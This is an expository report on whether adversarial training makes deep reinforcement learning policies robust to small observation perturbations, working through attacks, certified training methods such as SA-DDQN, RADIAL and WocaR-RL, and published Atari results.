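# Does adversarial training make reinforcement learning policies robust?

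## Policies, perturbations and non-robust features

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network receives an observation, such as the screen of a video game, and outputs an action. The environment returns a new observation and a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that it collects more reward over time. The trained network is a policy, a function from observations to actions. Researchers have known since 2017 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the observations can make a policy fail. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists these changes among the most extensively studied attacks in the field.

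One common defence is to change how policies are trained, but researchers disagree about whether this makes them robust. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, reported policies for Atari video games that kept their score under attack. For the simplest game, they also proved that no perturbation up to a fixed size would have changed any action the policy took. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed policies from the same training method and still found directions of high sensitivity, in new places and with sharper peaks. Such results are hard to compare because, as Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) complain in *RoAd-RL*, most studies use their own attacks, perturbation sizes and metrics. Mohan and colleagues add that no universally effective defence has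 yet emerged.

The disagreement matters because a policy can withstand the attack it was trained against and still rely on fragile patterns. A high score under one attack shows that this attack fails, but not whether the policy's choices depend on, for example, the ball or a pixel pattern that correlates with the ball and that a slightly different perturbation would reverse.

### One observation in Pong

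Pong, the Atari game with two paddles and a ball, is simple enough to carry all the definitions. Formally it is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The player gains 1 for each point won and loses 1 for each point lost, and play stops when one side has 21 points. The return, which is the total reward in an episode, therefore runs from −21 to 21. (Training usually maximises the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, while the scores in papers are mostly plain totals.)

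In the set-up of Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, an observation consists of the last four frames, in greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. Four of them make 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. A deep Q-network, or DQN, turns these numbers into one Q-value per action: its estimate of the return that follows from taking that action now and playing well afterwards. The policy takes the action with the largest Q-value, $a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. The margin is the lead of that action over the runner-up:

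$$m(s) = Q(s,a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the Q-values are 0.80 for "up", 0.78 for "stay" and 0.30 for "down". The policy moves the paddle up, but the margin between "up" and "stay" is only 0.02. An attacker who can reduce that margin by slightly more than 0.02 will change the action.

How much may the attacker alter? Zhang and colleagues write $B(s)$ for the set of permitted observations, and in their experiments it is a ball around the true one,

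$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|s - \hat{s}\|_\infty \leq \epsilon\},$$

which means that no single number may move by more than $\epsilon$. This is the perturbation ball. Their Atari experiments set $\epsilon$ to 1/255, one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker replaces $s$ with some $\hat{s}$ from the ball, and the policy computes its action from $\hat{s}$. The game, however, continues from $s$. Nothing has happened to the real ball or the real paddle, just as a car with a false GPS reading is still where it was.

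A linear approximation helps explain how a change of 1/255 per pixel can matter. If the margin were a weighted sum of the pixels, an attacker could shift every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight $w_i$, and the margin would fall by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 28,224 weights of equal size, the total is 28,224 times the effect of changing one pixel. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel, typically leaving about $\sqrt{28{,}224} = 168$ times the effect of one pixel, so the chosen perturbation is about 168 times as strong as random noise of the same size. Real networks are not linear, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that they are close enough to linear for this kind of attack to work, citing as evidence that attacks requiring very little computation succeed against image classifiers.

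Unlike an image classifier's mistake, a policy's mistake changes the inputs the policy receives next. If a game-playing policy moves its paddle the wrong way, the next frame shows the paddle in the wrong place, perhaps in a position that rarely came up in training, and the attacker can perturb that frame too. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as perturbations compounding along trajectories.

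Zhang and colleagues give a toy example with three states and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ from every state. An adversary then shows the agent the second state whenever it is in the first, and the first whenever it is in the second or third. The policy now picks the wrong action every time, and its value drops to 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. This adversary can show any state in place of any other, which gives it far more power than one limited to changing each pixel by 1/255, so the example doesn't show how likely such a collapse is in practice. It does show that a policy can be insensitive to perturbations without playing well, since the coin-flipping policy ignores its observations entirely.

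### The first attacks

The main attacks on policies come from image classification. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises a cost $J$, so the perturbation is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y))$. Projected gradient descent repeats this step and clips the result back into the perturbation ball each time. Madry and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as an attack strong enough to train defences against, and *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes it as a multistep variant of the fast gradient sign method. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that alters the action. In the form that Korkmaz gives for policies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial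 Features Across MDPs* (2022), it minimises $c \cdot J(s_{\mathrm{adv}}) + \|s_{\mathrm{adv}} - s\|_2^2$.

For a classifier, $y$ in the cost is the correct label. Huang and colleagues had no correct label for a frame of Pong, so they assumed that the policy plays well and used its top action as $y$. They attacked policies trained with the algorithms DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). TRPO and A3C learn a probability distribution over actions. In many cases $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the average return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable on three of the four games. Perturbations computed on one policy also harmed policies trained from other random starting points and, to a lesser extent, policies trained with other algorithms.

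A perturbation of 0.001 is smaller than one step of an 8-bit image, which is about 0.004 on this scale, so it disappears when the image is converted back to 8 bits. Huang and colleagues point this out to show how invisible the change is. But it also means that the attacker must alter the network's input directly and could not deliver the attack through an ordinary image file. The later standard of 1/255 is the smallest change that such a file can hold.

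*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017), a concurrent study, tested only an A3C policy playing Pong at 42 by 42 pixels. Random noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the policy and noise of 0.05 severely degraded it, whereas gradient-sign perturbations succeeded at far lower levels. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in the nine frames between worked as well as computing a new one for each frame, so the same perturbation stayed harmful across neighbouring states. When Kos and Song perturbed frames only when the policy's own value estimate was high, about 120 perturbations per episode did much more damage than 125 at regular intervals. In Pong, a changed action does far more harm when the ball is about to arrive than when it is moving away.

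They also tried to defend the policy by training it further on perturbed frames. It then withstood gradient-sign attacks, including some larger than any it had trained on. But when they plotted its actions around a single frame, along the attack direction and a random direction perpendicular to it, the regions for the different actions were no smoother than before and seemed even more fragmented. The plot covers one frame of one game in a short workshop paper, so it is weak evidence. Still, the later dispute is about the same two findings, that returns under attack improved and that the decision boundary looked no better.

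Behzadan and Munir's *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) recounts their earlier finding that an attacker can disrupt learning itself by perturbing observations during training.

### What a non-robust feature is

Why should a perturbation computed on one network harm another? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an answer for image classifiers, and much of the argument about policies borrows its vocabulary. They consider inputs $x$ with a label $y$ that is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

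$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount factor) if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every input. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the set of permitted perturbations of $x$, and let

$$u(x,y) = \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)$$

be the lowest value to which an attacker can push the product of label and feature. The condition is then that this lowest value is still at least $\gamma$ on average over the data: $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[u(x,y)] \geq \gamma$.

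A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. For a linear feature $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and the perturbation ball defined above, the worst perturbation lowers the correlation with the label by exactly $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. A feature with a correlation of 0.3 is therefore non-robust if this amount exceeds 0.3, because an attacker can then make the correlation negative. Ordinary training does not penalize the use of such a feature, since it helps to predict the label.

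The main evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose another class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a human, the new training set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it still reached good accuracy on the original test images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. This would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, because two networks that learn from the same data are likely to pick up the same fragile patterns.

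Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their account has limits, citing adversarial examples by Nakkiran that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that their test measures usefulness under only one training method, and proposes measuring it under several. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that there is still no consensus on the mechanism and propose a rival explanation. They argue that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can slightly activate many irrelevant features until their combined effect overwhelms the relevant one. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. If they are right, a fragile direction in a policy may result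 from how the network's features overlap, and need not correspond to any useful pattern in the game.

Both formulas are hard to apply to policies because they contain $y$. No one can supply the correct action for each frame of Pong, and the policy's own choice is a poor substitute. Kos and Song found that the six action codes in Pong produce only three distinct effects (up, down and nothing), so a perturbation can change the code without changing the paddle's movement. If the policy was about to make a mistake, changing its action may even help. Korkmaz's 2022 paper therefore measures harm by the drop in expected return, and calls a direction highly sensitive only if a small shift along it greatly lowers the expected return while a random shift of equal size does not. The paper also treats high sensitivity and small margin as equivalent, which isn't justified, because a margin belongs to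 one state and losing it doesn't lower the expected return if the top two actions there are equally good.

The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is also a problem, because the states in an episode depend on the policy's actions and therefore on the attack, whereas a classifier's test images are fixed. A fall in return also establishes only half of the definition of a non-robust feature. It shows that a direction is fragile, but showing that the policy gained anything from the pattern requires separate evidence, such as Ilyas and colleagues obtained by training on the perturbed images.

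### Training methods, proofs and measurements

Researchers use "robust" for policies trained in a certain way, policies that come with a proof, and policies that nobody has managed to break. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) separates empirical defences, which work through training, from certification methods, which give guarantees, but this distinction is still too coarse for the question in this report.

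Adversarial training is a procedure. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) sets it out as a game with two nested steps: an inner attack searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and an outer step updates the network's weights to lower the loss on what the attack found,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta, y)\right].$$

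The attack only approximates the inner maximum. If it misses the worst perturbation, the network never trains on it.

Certified training computes an upper bound on how bad any point in the perturbation ball could be and penalises that bound, rather than searching for a bad point. The bound may be loose, but it covers every point in the ball. SA-DDQN, the state-adversarial version of double deep Q-learning that Zhang and colleagues introduced, can use either this bound or an attack.

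A certificate is a proof about a trained policy, for example that no perturbation in the ball changes its action in a given state. The action certification rate is the share of visited states for which such a proof succeeds. Certified training makes proofs easier to obtain because it reduces the quantity the proof has to bound. The proof still has to be calculated for the trained network, and the calculation can fail.

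A policy can appear insensitive to perturbations because of how sensitivity is measured. A DQN policy picks the action with the largest Q-value, so a tiny change to one pixel almost never alters its output, and Huang and colleagues note that the gradient of the attack cost is zero for almost all inputs. A naive measurement would therefore show no sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities and used the resulting gradient for the attack, the same policies collapsed. Some defences also make gradients unreliable, by design or by accident. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes models with steps that have no gradient, or with random elements that make the estimated gradient wrong.

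Zhang and colleagues' results for Pong show the difference between these things. They attacked each policy with ten steps of projected gradient descent at $\epsilon = 1/255$ and averaged the results over 50 episodes.

| Training | Return without attack | Return under attack | Action certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, half of the frames attacked | 10.1 | −21.0 | 0 |
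| SA-DDQN with an attack in the inner step | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| SA-DDQN with a computed bound | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |

Adversarial training made the second policy play worse, and it still lost every point under attack. The third won every point under the same attack, although the calculation certified none of its frames. This means only that the calculation could not rule out a successful perturbation, not that one exists. The fourth has a certificate for every frame it visited, but only for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel.

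## The view that robust training works

Researchers who build defences start from a theorem about how much return an adversary can take away, and derive a training penalty from it. They report that policies trained with such penalties keep almost all of their return under attack in several games. Some also argue that the best policy for an undisturbed game is the most robust one. On this view, policies are fragile because of how they were trained, and better training can fix that.

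### Changing the observation but not the state

Zhang and colleagues use the term "state-adversarial Markov decision process" for a setting in which an attacker alters the observation while the game continues from the true state. They extend an ordinary Markov decision process with the set $B(s)$ and a rule $\nu$ by which the adversary picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from that set. They assume that the rule depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time. Many attacks on trained policies fit this description, because the network's weights stay fixed and the attacker computes each perturbation from the current frame.

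For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's "actions" are the observations it may show, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The value of the policy under its worst adversary, $\tilde V$, satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right].$$

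In a small environment, one can guess values for $\tilde V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until they stop changing. An Atari game has far too many states for that, but researchers can approximate the worst adversary by training it as a second agent, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021).

Finding the best policy against its own worst adversary is harder, and sometimes there is no such policy. In an ordinary decision process, one policy is best from every state, and it never needs to randomise. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither is true with an adversary, using their three-state example, in which the adversary can show any state in place of any other. Of the two actions, A earns the reward in states 2 and 3, and B earns it in state 1. A policy that always plays A has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state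 1, where it stays forever. A policy that always plays B cycles through the three states and gets about 33 from each. The coin-flipping policy gets 50 from each.

To be best from every state, a policy must get 100 from states 2 and 3, so it must play A whenever it sees either of them. It must also play A when it sees state 1, since otherwise the adversary would show it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3. But a policy that always plays A gets nothing from state 1, which is worse than flipping a coin there, so no policy is best from every state. This result assumes that the adversary can show the policy any state and that the best policy must be best from every state. A designer who cared only about the average over starting states could still rank the three policies.

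The more useful theorem bounds the loss for any given policy:

$$\max_{s}\left\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right\} \leq \alpha \max_{s} \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max_{s,a,s'} |R(s,a,s')|.$$

Here $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It runs from 0, when the two sets are the same, to 1, when no action has a positive probability in both. If no permitted perturbation changes the action probabilities in any state, the policy loses no expected reward.

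But the constant $\alpha$ is large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards no larger than 1, it is $2 \times 9{,}901 = 19{,}802$. In the three-state example no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound becomes uninformative once the action probabilities shift by more than 100/19,802, or about half a percentage point. A DQN policy always takes its highest-valued action, so the distance is either 0 or 1, and the bound is uninformative if an attacker can change the action in even one state. The theorem gives a good reason to train a policy not to change its action under attack, but it doesn't guarantee the return of a policy whose action still changes in some states.

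### The penalty in SA-DDQN

Ordinary deep Q-learning stores transitions: a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For each stored transition it computes a target, using an older copy of the network whose Q-values are $\bar Q$, and moves the current estimate towards it by minimising

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2.$$

(Double Q-learning, which SA-DDQN extends, selects $a'$ with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy.) This loss involves only frames that the game has produced, so it does not directly constrain the Q-values of frames that an attacker has altered.

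SA-DDQN adds a penalty for that. For each state in the sampled batch, it takes the network's current top action $a^*(s)$ and looks for the observation in the perturbation ball at which some rival action $b$ does best against it. Write $g_\theta(s)$ for the rival's lead at that observation:

$$g_\theta(s) = \max_{\hat s \in B(s),\; b \neq a^*(s)} \left[Q_\theta(\hat s, b) - Q_\theta(\hat s, a^*(s))\right].$$

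The penalty adds up these leads over the batch, but counts none of them as lower than $-c$, where $c$ is a small positive constant:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\left\{g_\theta(s),\; -c\right\}.$$

In the earlier Pong frame, "up" leads "stay" by 0.02. If the worst permitted perturbation gives "stay" a lead of 0.06 instead, the frame contributes 0.06 to the penalty, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this. With $c$ set to 0.1 for illustration, the contribution stays at −0.1 once "up" leads by more than 0.1 even under the worst perturbation, and widening the lead further no longer lowers the penalty. Without this cut-off, training could keep lowering the penalty by pushing apart the Q-values, which are supposed to estimate return.

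*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the penalty as a regularisation based on KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. That description fits the version that Zhang and colleagues made for PPO, an algorithm whose policies output a probability distribution over continuous actions such as joint torques. Its penalty is half the squared shift in the mean action, measured relative to the policy's own randomness. The Q-learning version, by contrast, contains only differences between Q-values.

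The penalty also differs from the theorem in that it sums over the states in a batch, whereas the theorem takes a maximum over all states. A rare state can therefore keep a flippable action while adding little to the penalty. The penalty also makes the network's currently preferred action harder to flip, whether or not that action is right.

To compute the penalty, the algorithm has to maximise over $\hat s$, using either projected gradient descent or convex relaxation. Projected gradient descent may fall short of the true maximum, so training can lower the value it finds while the true maximum stays high. Convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear step of the network with a looser condition that is easier to optimise. This gives an upper bound on the true maximum, so lowering the bound limits the worst case.

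### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation finds such a bound with less computation than any other method. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value the network computes, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the half-width of the new interval is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

An example network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.7$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The hidden units compute $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and a rectifier then replaces any negative result with zero (neither is negative here). The outputs are $Q_{\text{up}} = h_1 + h_2$ and $Q_{\text{stay}} = h_1 - h_2$.

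| Quantity | Without attack | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $Q_{\text{up}}$ | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| $Q_{\text{stay}}$ | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

The policy always moves up, but this calculation can't prove it because the intervals for the two actions overlap between 1.0 and 1.2. $Q_{\text{up}}$ is $2x_1$ and $Q_{\text{stay}}$ is $2x_2$, so "up" leads by at least $2(0.6 - 0.5) = 0.2$ whatever the attacker does. The bound is loose because it treats the hidden units as if they could reach their extremes independently. To bring $Q_{\text{up}}$ down to 1.0, the attacker would need $x_2 = 0.3$ to minimise $h_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ to minimise $h_2$ at the same time.

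Bounding the lead directly works better in this case. $Q_{\text{up}} - Q_{\text{stay}}$ equals $2h_2$, which lies between 0.2 and 1.0, so the lead is always positive, which proves that "up" always has a higher value than "stay". In a deep network the bounds can get looser with every layer, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers found training on pure interval bounds unstable for this reason. They therefore combined interval bounds with a backward calculation that gives tighter bounds, which takes roughly three times as much computation as running the network when implemented efficiently.

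### RADIAL: not every change of action matters

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, went back to plain interval bounds but changed what the penalty measures. Their method, RADIAL, mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one, $\kappa \mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, where $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Write $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ for the lower and upper limits of a Q-value inside the ball. For a state $s$ in which the agent took action $a$, the adversarial loss is

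$$\sum_y D(s,y)\cdot \max\left(0,\; \overline Q(s,y) - \underline Q(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(s,y)\right),$$

where $D(s,y) = \max(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y))$ is the amount by which the estimated value of $a$ exceeds that of the alternative $y$.

In the small network, with $a$ = "up", $D$ is 0.6 and the intervals overlap by 0.2. The bracket is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The loss reaches zero only when a gap of at least half the original difference separates the intervals. If "stay" were only 0.02 worse than "up", multiplying by $D$ would make the loss almost zero, however much the intervals overlapped. This is sensible because an attacker who swaps two equally good actions does no harm. SA-DDQN penalises a flip between equally good actions as heavily as a flip to a disastrous one, if the gaps in the perturbed frame are the same. The algorithm treats $D$ as a constant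 during training, so that training doesn't avoid the penalty by shrinking the differences between the network's Q-values.

The simpler bounds also make training faster. On their own hardware, Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL in 17 hours, including the standard training that comes first, and SA-DDQN in 35 hours.

### WocaR-RL: estimating the worst return

Both penalties apply to one state at a time, and *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argues that this misses part of the danger. Its example is two policies that walk home without hitting any rocks, one passing close to a bomb and the other staying well away from it. A penalty on changes of action may make both equally steady, but a slight deviation is fatal only on the route near the bomb, so a robust agent should prefer the other route.

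Their method, WocaR-RL, learns a second set of Q-values, $\underline Q^\pi$, for the return that a policy would get under the worst attack. From the bounds on the network's outputs it works out which actions an attacker could induce in the next state, a set written $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')$, and then uses the target

$$r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline Q^\pi(s', a').$$

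Suppose the reward is 0 and an attacker could induce "up" or "stay" in the next frame, but not "down". If the worst-attack values of "up", "stay" and "down" are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.9, the target is 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. The value of "down" is excluded because no permitted perturbation can induce that action. Repeating this step carries the damage from later attacks back to earlier states, so an action that leads towards the bomb gets a low value long before the bomb is near.

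Training then favours actions with a high value both ordinarily and under the worst attack, and puts more weight on steadiness in states where the choice of action matters most. This uses only experience the agent already collects, whereas training an adversary as a second agent requires extra play. On a simulated walking robot, Liang and colleagues report a worst-case return 20% higher than that of one such adversary-training method, with about half the training samples.

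They prove that, with the exact set of inducible actions, repeating this step converges to the true worst-attack value. In practice the bounds may include actions that no attacker could induce, so the estimate errs toward pessimism, which is safe. But a neural network fits these values from samples, and its errors can make the estimate too high or too low. The estimate can therefore guide training, but it isn't a guaranteed lower bound on the true value.

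### Returns with and without an attack

Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the return under ten steps of projected gradient descent at 1/255. Most of the figures come from Li and colleagues, who trained every robust policy for a further 4.5 million steps from the same standard network. RADIAL's figures for Freeway and RoadRunner come from Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
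|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,317 / 22 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DDQN with an attack | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 1,249 / 966 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| SA-DDQN with a computed bound | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.2 / 33.4 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 44,495 / 44,445 |

Under attack, the standard policies lose almost all of their return, while any loss by RADIAL's policies is too small to distinguish from chance. SA-DDQN with a bound is nearly as steady but scores about four points lower in Freeway even without an attack. SA-DDQN with an attack in the inner step loses between a fifth and two fifths of its return in games other than Pong. In Li and colleagues' reimplementation, WocaR-RL scored 1,315 in BankHeist without an attack and 1,312 with one.

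An older form of adversarial training did far worse. When Zhang and colleagues put attacked frames into the training data, as Behzadan and Munir had done, the RoadRunner policy scored 22,944 without an attack and 14 with one. The term "adversarial training" therefore covers methods with opposite results, and a failure of the older method isn't evidence against the newer ones. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the policies trained with bounds using 50 steps instead of 10, and the returns fell no further.

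Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL on a harder benchmark, which generates new game levels at random. In Fruitbot, one of its games, they trained policies on 200 levels and evaluated them on the full range. Under an attack of size 5/255, the return of a standard policy fell from 26.1 to 8.5, whereas RADIAL's only fell from 26.1 to 25.8. The protection therefore extends beyond the frames that the policy saw in training. But in Jumper, another of the games, RADIAL performed worse than the standard policy when there was no attack, scoring 6.6 on the training levels compared with 8.7.

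Some of their other results give reason for caution about the attack. A policy trained with A3C and no defence still scored 21.0 in Pong at 1/255, and 31,040 in RoadRunner, where it usually scored 34,420. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that its pooling layers absorb small changes and that its more random training taught it to cope with occasional wrong moves. Either way, a policy can survive this attack without robust training. They also noticed that attacks sometimes raise the return, as in RADIAL's Freeway figures, because the attack is designed only to change the action, and the new action may be a good one. High returns under this attack therefore don't rule out greater damage from one designed to cause the worst action.

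### Can the best policy also be the robust one?

Li and colleagues argue that designers rarely have to trade return against robustness, although the nonexistence theorem suggests that they do. Let $Q^*$ be the true optimal Q-values, as opposed to a network's estimates. Li and colleagues' "consistency assumption" is that every observation in the perturbation ball around a state has the same best action under $Q^*$ as the state itself. This is a fairly natural assumption in Pong, where changing pixels by 1/255 doesn't move the ball and so doesn't change where the paddle should go.

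Under this assumption, a policy that takes the $Q^*$-best action for whatever it observes will choose correctly under every permitted perturbation, so it keeps the full optimal return. No other policy can do better in the worst case, because the adversary can leave the observations unchanged, and no policy exceeds the optimal return without perturbations. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore also the optimal robust policy. Zhang and colleagues' three-state example doesn't contradict this, because its adversary can swap states that have different best actions.

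The argument depends on how often the assumption fails. Li and colleagues prove that it can fail only within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best, or where $Q^*$ jumps and the best action changes with it. They estimate that the failing states have a volume of order $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $\epsilon = 1/255$ and thousands of pixels, that volume would be effectively zero.

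This estimate looks too optimistic. The corollary that yields it for continuous $Q^*$ assumes that only finitely many states have ties. But suppose "up" is best in one region of a connected state space and "down" is best in another. The best two actions must then tie somewhere on any path between the regions. In two or more dimensions, these ties form a boundary, and the volume within $\epsilon$ of it shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, far more slowly than $\epsilon^d$. The failing states form a thin layer around every such boundary. With a continuous $Q^*$, a wrong action inside that layer loses little value at the time because the two actions are almost equally good there, but an adversary can exploit the layer at every step.

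Images raise another problem. Pong never shows a frame with thousands of slightly altered pixels, so such a frame has no true Q-values until someone decides which state it represents. The obvious choice is the state in the frame that the attacker started from. The assumption then holds as long as no altered image could have come from two frames with different best actions. That seems safe in Pong at 1/255, because moving the ball changes some pixels by much more. It seems much less safe for a robot whose observation is a list of positions and velocities, because a slightly altered list describes another state that the robot could be in. Li and colleagues confine their work to discrete actions. Their direct evidence is a set of example frames in which an attack changes the network's action but not, in their judgement, the best action. As they acknowledge elsewhere, nobody knows $Q^*$ for these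 games, so the examples illustrate the assumption but don't measure how often it holds.

### Average error and worst error

Even if the optimal policy is robust, networks trained to learn it are fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. Deep Q-learning minimises the average error over the states that the agent visits, and this average can be small even when errors are large in small regions of the state space.

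Picture the states as points on a line from 0 to 1, with $\epsilon = 0.01$. Let a network be exactly right except in 100 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.0001 wide, where its error is 1 and it picks the wrong action. The average error is only 0.01, and an undisturbed agent will almost never land in a spike. But every state has a spike within 0.01 of it, so an attacker can always reach one. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every average-type measure: the network can be as close to $Q^*$ as one likes and still have an adversarial observation near every state. If the maximum error is small instead, they show for the same environment that the vulnerable states shrink to a set of size about $2\epsilon$. (That remaining set is the thin layer again, around a point where the best action changes.)

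The proof shows that a small average error permits this kind of fragility, but not that trained networks have such spikes. A small maximum error is also very hard to achieve. Since $Q^*$ is unknown, training uses the Bellman error, the gap between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The standard bound on the maximum Q-value error is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the maximum Bellman error, or 100 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. To protect a true margin of 0.02, the Q-values must be accurate to within 0.01. Guaranteeing that accuracy with this bound would require a Bellman error below 0.0001 in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

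No algorithm can check every state, so Li and colleagues use a substitute in their method, CAR-DQN. For each transition in a batch it finds the perturbation of $s$ that makes the error largest,

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left| r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a') - Q_\theta(\hat s, a)\right|,$$

and then gives more weight to the transitions with the largest results. A coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much more. At $\lambda = 0$ only the worst transition counts, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity all of them count equally.

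To show that the maximum matters, they compare CAR-DQN with networks trained on average Bellman errors. Those networks collapse under attack in nearly every case. But CAR-DQN differs from them both in searching the perturbation ball and in emphasising the worst transitions. Their results for different values of $\lambda$ make it possible to separate the two. The cells again give the return without and with an attack.

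| Game | Average error, no search of the ball | Search of the ball, all transitions equal | Search of the ball, worst transitions weighted up ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 20.6 / 20.7 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 27 | 1,326 / 1,316 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 40,890 / 36,760 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

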